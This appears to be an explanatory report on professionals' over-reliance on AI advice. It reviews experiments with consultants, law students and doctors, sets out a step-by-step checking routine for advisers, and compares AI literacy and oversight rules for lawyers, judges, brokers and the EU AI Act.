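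A doctor who saw that many false alarms might start ignoring them. She might also check the red cases more carefully than the green ones, as the cues encourage. That would save her time and catch some errors, but she would be relying on the other models to identify the cases that need checking. If they made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the green light would give her another reason to accept it.

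## Which kinds of instruction and working procedure improve reliance?

In an experiment with management consultants, researchers randomly chose who received a lesson on using the AI, unlike in the trials with Pakistani doctors. On a task designed so that the AI would fail, the consultants who had the lesson did worst, though the gap between them and the other AI users could be due to chance. Lessons on where a particular tool fails, and procedures that make people think before they accept an answer, have reduced errors in some experiments and made no difference in others.

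### A lesson on using GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could help with. The other 373 had to advise a fictional company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given both.

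One group of consultants had no AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 along with videos and documents that gave an overview of prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests so that a model gives useful answers. The table shows the results for the brand task. The graders who scored the arguments did not know which recommendation was right.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
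| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Quality of argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it. The evidence for a difference between the two GPT-4 groups is weaker, with a *p*-value between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the other factors included in the analysis. The group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval for this difference of about −1 to 22 percentage points. The overview may therefore have done no harm, or it may have led about a fifth of the consultants to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided.

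If 84.5% of each group would have been right alone, and GPT-4 helped none of the others, then roughly 16% of the consultants who could have solved the case went wrong because they had GPT-4 (1 − 0.706/0.845). For the group that also received the overview, the figure is roughly 29%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes these errors to over-reliance rather than ignorance of the task, and the control group's score supports this. Low stakes probably don't explain the errors, because the firm told supervisors who the best performers were.

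The overview seems to have helped on the shoe task. Consultants who had it scored 5.86 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 alone and 4.38 for those without AI, and the difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant in the main analysis. We would expect this pattern of better work where GPT-4 was good and worse work where it was bad if the overview made people rely more on the model whatever the task. That would be a change in readiness to accept, with no improvement in discrimination. But the experiment can't measure discrimination, because different consultants did the two tasks and only one task was of a kind that GPT-4 did badly.

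The experiment didn't test why the overview might increase over-reliance. A better prompt usually produces a fuller and better organised answer, which consultants might take as a sign that the analysis is sound. They may also assume that a tool their employer teaches them to use suits the task. Or they may have left more of the reading to GPT-4. Consultants given the overview finished nearly five minutes sooner than the other GPT-4 users, a statistically significant difference, but good prompting saves time even for someone who reads everything.

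A supervisor who read only the recommendations could easily have missed the mistake. Among consultants who gave the wrong answer, those with GPT-4 argued for it more persuasively, scoring 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without. The supervisor would have had to go back to the interview notes to find the mistake.

### AI for the first memo or the last revision

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested a procedure that included checking the AI's work. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part in autumn 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. They completed four tasks about one unfamiliar area of law:

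1. They read five legal sources, 12 pages in all, and wrote a short memo that combined them into a rule. They had up to 75 minutes, and a randomly chosen half used AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, in up to 60 minutes and without AI.
4. They revised the second memo in 20 minutes, and everyone used AI.

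In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, describes the AI group's first task. The students uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to combine them into a rule. They were then supposed to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's answer against them and ask about anything unclear.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the students who used Gemini wrote first memos 50% to 70% better than the control group's, and also did better on the second memo. The professors had expected them to do worse on the second, because Gemini had done some of their thinking for them. The advantage on the second memo disappeared when the professors controlled for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over to the second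 memo.

The students may also have had better notes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who trains lawyers and commented on a draft of the paper, says they could consult their first memo while writing the second. Having a clear statement of the rule in front of her would probably help a student apply it, even if she understood it no better. The closed-book questions test understanding more directly, and the professors report that using AI did not reduce comprehension there. A gain on those questions would support Schwarcz's explanation more strongly than the second memo does, though six questions could easily miss a modest difference.

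Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) debated whether the control group had enough time to read. Someone, apparently Schwarcz, replied that the 75-minute limit was based on a pilot test and that the control group used 69 minutes on average. A critic objected that people who finish within a limit may still have hurried, and put the AI group's average at 61 minutes. AI's main benefit was a better memo. If both averages are right, the AI group took only about 12% less time, perhaps because the students still had to read the sources.

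In the last task, weaker memos improved but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise, though he calls this speculation. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports his advice to limit AI use when tired or close to a deadline. The advice is sensible, but the trial didn't compare rested students with tired ones.

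Some of the pattern could also have appeared without AI. A memo that gets a very high mark often had a generous grader, so it tends to get a lower mark the second time, even if nobody changes a word. Very low marks tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone revised with AI, so the study had no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an older trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The larger gains in the Minnesota trial could come from the newer model, the instructions or the choice of task. The Minnesota trial also doesn't show how well the students rejected Gemini's errors, because they could have written better memos by accepting its good output.

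### Lessons about AI and lessons about one tool

A general lesson on machine learning explains how systems learn from data and why they make mistakes. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied such lessons with members of the public, who lack a lawyer's or doctor's ability to judge the subject matter. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also a study of laypeople, used tutorials on recognising deceptive texts with a model's help. Guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly increase participants' trust in its predictions. Participants found the tutorial useful but couldn't understand why certain features pointed to deception, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what they had learned.

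General lessons are easy to provide because a firm can give everyone the same hour of training, and the principles remain true when the vendor updates the model. But the lessons offer the same guidance for every case. An adviser who learns that models do badly on unusual cases still has to recognise which cases are unusual for the model she uses. If she can't, the lesson can only make her more or less suspicious of all the model's output.

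Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people which cases call for suspicion. Their method has four steps:

1. They record how people decide without the AI, and when people rely on it if nobody has taught them anything.
2. For each past case, they compare the person's error with the AI's to see which of the two was the better guide.
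3. Software looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits lead them to rely on the wrong one. A group counts only if it is large enough, if the same advice suits nearly all of its cases, and if following that advice would prevent enough errors.
4. A language model describes each group in plain words, and new users learn these descriptions before they start work.

A law firm could apply the same idea with a spreadsheet. Suppose its records show that lawyers who used the research tool got eight of 30 questions about filing deadlines wrong, and suppose lawyers working without it would have got three wrong. A rule to ignore the tool on deadlines would then prevent five errors. If the tool did better than the lawyers on questions about damages, the firm would need a rule to follow the tool there, and a general warning against it would do harm.

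Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. When people looked for traffic lights in unclear images, the lessons improved their combined accuracy with the AI by 5.2% compared with no lesson. On multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. Without the lesson, showing people a recommendation on each question about whether to use the AI made their results worse. Colour-coded (traffic-light) ratings helped doctors in Pakistan, but such prompts can't be assumed to work everywhere.

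The tasks may differ in how easily people can recognise the cases a rule describes. A driver can see that an image is dark, but it's harder to tell that a question belongs to a group on which a language model does badly. In an earlier version of the lesson, participants had to work out and describe for themselves where the AI did well or badly. Only half of them got it right, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards. They might have been better at the task anyway, but the result suggests that a firm should check whether people have learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses before assuming the training worked.

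This kind of instruction could improve discrimination, since it calls for different responses to different cases. It also takes the most preparation, because someone has to collect past cases with known answers. A consultant who learned in 2023 that GPT-4 overlooked clues in interview notes would need to check whether a 2026 model does the same.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One advantage of procedures over lessons is that they operate at the moment of decision. A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors did.

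They then tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In one design, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

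Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. The combined result doesn't show how much answering first contributed. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

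Answering first might improve discrimination because an adviser can then use disagreement with the AI to choose which cases to check, even if she knows nothing about how it works. Suppose she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 74% of the questions, and the AI will be right on about 97% of those, but on only about 69% of the questions where they disagree. If she sees the AI's answer first, it may influence her own, and agreement is then much weaker evidence that the AI is right.

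Answering before seeing the AI's advice helps a professional less if her errors overlap with the AI's. The benefit also depends on what she does when they disagree, because she could just defend her first answer. The fall in over-reliance that Buçinca and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that people became better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing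 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that interrupting people too much can overload them and make their work worse.

Writing an answer first also takes time in every case. Suppose it takes an adviser 15 minutes and the AI is right nine times in ten. Suppose the step raises the share of wrong AI advice that she overrules from 20% to 50%, but lowers her accuracy where the AI is right by one percentage point. In 100 cases she would spend 25 hours, prevent three errors and make about one new one, so each net error avoided would take roughly 12 hours. If her accuracy where the AI is right fell by more than 3.3 points, the step would cause more errors than it prevented. Twelve hours may be worth spending to avoid a mistake in the sale of a company, but a firm would hardly spend that long to avoid one in a routine letter. Since people dislike the step,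 they may also drop it once nobody requires it.

### When explanations help

Adding an explanation to the AI's advice takes less effort from the user but usually helps less. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a narrow AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

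These averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. Tests that use only correct advice can't reveal this failure. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its AI was right in every case, so anything that made people more willing to agree with it would have raised their accuracy.

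Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition. Suppose a tool tells a lawyer that a contract allows a client to leave on 30 days' notice. She can check this in a minute if the tool links to the notice clause, but if it adds a paragraph about the contract's commercial purpose, assessing that paragraph takes her almost as long as answering the question herself.

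An explanation of the second kind can improve discrimination because it exposes some wrong answers and confirms right ones. The explanations in the car-price experiment mainly made people more willing to agree. The lawyer doesn't have to remember a link as she would a lesson, but it helps only if she opens it, and it can't show her what the tool left out, such as a later amendment that changed the notice period.

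### A routine for an adviser

The following routine combines these findings. For example, a small manufacturer might ask its lawyer whether it can end a supply contract early. The lawyer has the contract, two amendments, some emails and a general-purpose model that can read these documents. A financial adviser could use the same steps to check whether a client can cash in an investment without a charge.

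| Step | In this case | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the tool's record on similar questions | The firm's notes say that it sometimes overlooks amendments | Tested: similar lessons helped on one task and had no effect on another |
| 2. Skim the documents and write a provisional answer | "Probably yes, but check the notice period" | Tested: forcing designs reduced over-reliance among laypeople, but failed in decisions about psychiatric risk |
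| 3. Ask the tool for an answer from the documents, with the passage behind each claim, and don't reveal the provisional answer | The tool reports 30 days' notice and cites clause 14 | Partly tested: law students wrote better memos with AI; hiding the answer is an inference from the hint experiments |
| 4. Read the cited passages, then look for anything that contradicts them | The second amendment replaced clause 14 and requires 90 days | Partly tested: the law students had instructions to check the sources, but the trial didn't isolate their effect |
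| 5. Record which document settles any disagreement | The second amendment | Inference |
| 6. Write the advice, and compare any AI revision with the original line by line | The tool has changed "may owe a fee" to "will owe a fee" | Inference: some strong student memos got worse in revision, but the trial didn't test this precaution |
| 7. Add the tool's error to the firm's notes, with the date and version | "Missed an amendment" | Inference from the lessons on a tool's failures |

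Steps 2 and 3 differ from the Minnesota procedure, in which students used AI from the start. A provisional answer gives the lawyer something to compare with the tool's answer, while an early AI summary can help her understand unfamiliar law. If she knows too little to form a view, a guess won't help her detect errors, so it makes more sense to begin with the summary and spend the time saved on the sources. Neither the consultants' experiment nor the Minnesota trial compared the two orders.

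Some steps also matter more than others. In this example the tool quoted a real clause accurately, so opening the citation would not have revealed the mistake. The lawyer found it because she searched the rest of the file, and she knew from the note in step 1 what to search for. If she runs short of time, she can skip the AI revision in step 6 and send her own draft.

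## What do professional rules require people to understand?

Most professional rules require less knowledge of AI than the routine above does. Lawyers and judges must know in general terms what AI tools can do and where they fail, and must check the output before they use it. The rules in the United States, England and Pakistan don't expressly require them to know a tool's error rate or to show that they can tell its right answers from wrong ones.

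These rules impose duties to understand the tool, verify its output and supervise other people who use it. A lawyer can fulfil one duty and breach another, for example by checking all her own citations but letting a trainee file a brief that nobody has checked.

### Rules for lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The ABA can't discipline anyone, but state authorities often draw on its opinions when they interpret their own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool they use can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. They can get that understanding by studying the tool or by asking someone who knows it, and they have to keep their knowledge up to date.

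The word "specific" means that a general knowledge of AI may not be enough. The lawyer for State Farm who wrongly believed that her tool was connected to Westlaw might have understood hallucination in general, but she arguably lacked a reasonable understanding of her own tool.

How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. If she has compared a tool's summaries of some contracts with the originals and found them accurate, the ABA doesn't necessarily expect her to read all the remaining contracts, since the tool would then save her little time. But a small sample gives limited assurance. If 50 randomly chosen summaries contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or about 58 faulty summaries in the next 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for sorting documents, but not for finding one clause that could stop the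 sale of a company.

Under the same opinion, a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI. Lawyers who supervise others must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that their colleagues and assistants follow the professional rules.

California may turn some of its guidance into binding rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* responds to an August 2025 request from the state's Supreme Court to consider this change. Public comment closed in May 2026. The same month, the State Bar's trustees approved its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaces a 2023 version. Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, lists supervising the use of AI and verifying its output among the duties the new guidance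 covers.

The new version also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks without a prompt for each step. Verifying the output of such a system is harder to separate from supervising the system itself. If an agent searches for cases, discards some and drafts a motion, the lawyer can check the cases in the draft, but she also needs to know how the agent chose which ones to discard.

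### Rules for judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales and to their clerks and assistants. Under the guidance, judges should have a basic understanding of an AI tool's capabilities and potential limitations before using it. They must check the accuracy of its information before relying on it, and must always read the underlying documents. If staff use AI in their work for a judge, the judge should discuss it with them and make sure they use it appropriately. This last duty would have been little help to Judge Neals in New Jersey, because his intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone.

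The judiciary also advises judges that AI is a poor way to look for new information they can't verify, but may be useful for finding material they would recognise as correct. Recognition alone would be a weak check, because an invented case can contain a familiar principle, as *R v J* apparently did. The judiciary therefore also tells judges to check the final material against authoritative legal sources.

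Some of the guidance's description of AI is already doubtful. Judges read that public chatbots don't answer from authoritative databases and don't produce convincing legal analysis. But many chatbots can now search the web, and in the Vals AI test of July 2025 ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy on questions about American law. ChatGPT may do worse on English law, but a judge who knew only the guidance's description could still reject good output.

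Pakistan's judges have to document more than English judges, who generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment. Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026) reports that Pakistan's National Judicial Policy Making Committee issued its *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* in April 2026. The guidelines require a judge who uses AI support to record her own independent reasoning. Users of AI in the judiciary must also be able to identify the passages it generated and explain how they verified them.

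People tend to check an AI's output less as it keeps looking right, and a written record of each check could counter this. But Pakistani judges don't have to write down their reasoning before they see the AI's answer. A judge who writes it afterwards may only be finding reasons for the AI's conclusion, and she loses the chance to notice that she would have decided differently.

The Pakistani guidelines allow AI for legal research, initial summaries and sample drafts. Judges and staff must receive appropriate training on what AI tools can and can't do, but the national body that "may" organise it isn't required to. The guidelines contain no test of what judges have learned and no penalty for ignoring the rules.

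Many courts have had no rules on AI. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, in which up to 44% of people working in the justice system had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, and her report doesn't bind courts. She argues that the right to an independent tribunal requires a human judge. She also argues that judges should have support to acquire AI literacy and be able to consult technologists, lawyers and the public about which AI systems to adopt, if any. To take part in that decision, a judge has to understand AI well enough to reject a system altogether, which requires more knowledge than checking a citation.

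### A rule for financial advisers

American brokers must understand the investment they recommend, but not necessarily the software that suggested it. Under Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020, a broker must use reasonable care to understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation to a retail customer, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms, reminded them in a 2024 notice that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

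If a chatbot suggests a bond fund for a retired couple, the broker can look up the fund's fees and holdings without knowing anything about language models. But whether the fund suits the couple better than the alternatives is a matter of judgement, and the chatbot's argument may influence hers even if every fact in it is right.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets out duties about AI literacy (Article 4) and human oversight (Article 14). Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. A deployer can be a company, a court, a hospital or a person working alone.

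The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, weakened Article 4 but did not abolish it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both versions. Before the change, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they have to take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

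The European Commission had originally proposed to replace the duty on firms by making itself and the member states responsible for promoting AI literacy. The Council of the European Union said in a draft that a uniform duty on all firms was ineffective. The final text keeps a duty on firms and also requires the Commission and member states to help firms fulfil it. The EU said it made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones most.

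The new wording makes a breach hard to prove. Under the old version, an authority could have argued that a hospital's doctors didn't know enough. Now a hospital that gives its doctors a suitable course has a good defence even if they learned little from it. National authorities supervise most deployers. The Act as adopted in 2024 set no scale of fines for breaching Article 4, so any fine depended on national law.

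The Act's definition of AI literacy also has little to do with the ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. It covers the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, so a doctor could meet the definition and still accept a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an AI system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding, but it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

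The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes AI intended to help judges interpret facts and law. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A model on the market by the relevant date generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A law firm's research tool isn't on the list, so Article 14 won't protect the firm's clients.

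### How deep the required knowledge goes

| Rule | Knowledge required | What the user must do with the output |
|---|---|---|
| ABA opinion, American lawyers | Reasonable understanding of the specific tool | Verify it as far as the tool and task require |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, English and Welsh judges | Basic understanding of capabilities and limitations | Check its accuracy and read the underlying documents |
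| National Judicial Policy Making Committee, Pakistani courts | Training on capabilities and limitations | Identify AI passages and explain how they were verified |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Awareness of opportunities, risks and harm, at no set level | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limitations, and awareness of automation bias | Interpret it correctly, and override it where necessary |

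The ABA opinion and Articles 14 and 26 come closest to requiring professionals to be competent with the specific tool they use. Knowledge of the specific tool is the right kind to require, but the ABA doesn't define how much understanding is reasonable. A lawyer who knows that her tool searches a legal database might meet the standard without knowing that it misses most of the relevant provisions, which she also needs to know.

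A requirement to be aware of over-reliance is weaker than a requirement to recognise specific errors. A radiologist can know that people tend to over-rely on software without knowing which of today's alerts is wrong. Doubting every alert could do as much harm as a blanket warning.

### Attendance, tests and courses ordered by judges

None of these rules requires professionals to pass a test before using AI. Article 26 requires competence but lets the deployer decide how to establish it. Lawyers in California can earn one hour of continuing education credit with a course on generative AI, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. The course materials include polling questions, but these are not an exam. The State Bar strongly encourages lawyers to prioritise education about AI but does not require it.

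An hour is much shorter than the courses researchers have studied. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. A certificate of attendance is therefore weak evidence that someone will catch a mistake.

A regulator could test this directly with a planted-error trial. Candidates might review 20 AI outputs, ten of them wrong, and have to catch at least seven of the errors to pass. Someone who catches 80% of errors would pass about 88% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 17% of the time. The ten correct outputs are needed to expose candidates who reject everything. The test would be expensive to maintain because examiners would need new cases whenever the tool changed. People also look harder for errors in an exam than at work, so passing would show that they can catch errors but not how often they do so in practice.

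Judges have also ordered lawyers to take courses as a penalty, including the Louisiana lawyer who filed quotations that Claude had invented. He would have learned little from a general lecture on hallucination. A lesson on the limits of a chatbot's corrections would have been more useful. So would an order to attach a copy of every case he cites for the next year, because he would have to find each case to comply.

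It's difficult to tell whether such courses work. Few lawyers would repeat a mistake that had brought them a fine and bad publicity, so a clean record afterwards isn't evidence that the course taught them anything. To find out, a court would have to compare lawyers who took a course with similar lawyers who received only the fine.

### Can people do what oversight rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require or encourage officials to oversee algorithms. Governments rely on such policies to gain an algorithm's benefits while a person catches its errors, but Green reviews evidence that people are mostly unable to catch them. He argues that the policies then do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors from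 the agency and the vendor to the official who was supposed to notice them.

Green wants an agency to show in advance, with evidence the public can examine, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of human oversight works. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from the process. Satterthwaite says that judges need realistic and clearly defined responsibilities for AI tools. She also notes that judges may face reprisals for departing from an algorithm's recommendation, so a judge who spots an error may still not correct it.

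Much of the evidence from courts and hospitals supports Green. For example, the bail judges overrode the algorithm poorly, and the trained doctors followed planted errors. But a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm, and the AI's false marks did not make very experienced readers of brain scans less accurate. Green's proposal suits these mixed results because it would require an agency to find out whether its own staff can do the job.

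One reply to Green is that a person can meet a duty to verify by looking things up, without sensing that the AI is wrong or knowing how it works. The High Court relied on this kind of duty in *Ayinde* when it held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources.

A lawyer needs little understanding of AI to check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. She can look it up in an official database, and the result doesn't depend on how much she trusts the chatbot. If she does this for every citation, she catches nearly all the invented cases and rejects almost no real ones, so she avoids the usual trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance. To find out whether a real case supports her argument, she has to read it, which takes legal skill but no knowledge of AI.

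Even here she has to know that asking the chatbot again doesn't count as a check, and looking up the citations won't reveal a contrary case the tool left out.

A risk estimate is different because the true probability isn't recorded anywhere. Suppose software gives a defendant a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. The judge can check the software's inputs, but if she releases him and he commits a crime, the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, since it implies that about three in ten such defendants will. If she detains him, she can't find out whether he would have committed one.

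The judge therefore can't comply with a rule that requires her to verify the estimate. In an analysis that Satterthwaite cites, UNESCO warns that if she has to give reasons for departing from the estimate, her reasoning may come to explain why she didn't follow the system rather than why she reached her decision.

A court system can check the estimates even though an individual judge can't. If defendants with a score of 30% offend only 20% of the time, the court would need the outcomes of about 150 released defendants with that score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One judge might take years to see that many, while a large court could collect them much sooner. The court would still have to allow for the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges detained. For estimates of this kind, Green's demand for evidence from the institution is more realistic than a duty on the individual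 judge.

In medicine, a doctor can often verify an AI's output only when it flags a problem. Further tests can confirm or refute an alert on a mammogram, but if the AI tags the images "normal", a duty to verify would help the woman only if someone read them again without relying on the tag. Screening programmes can limit the risk by tracking cancers that appear after a normal result and reporting how often the software missed them, but that information comes too late for the women whose cancers were missed.
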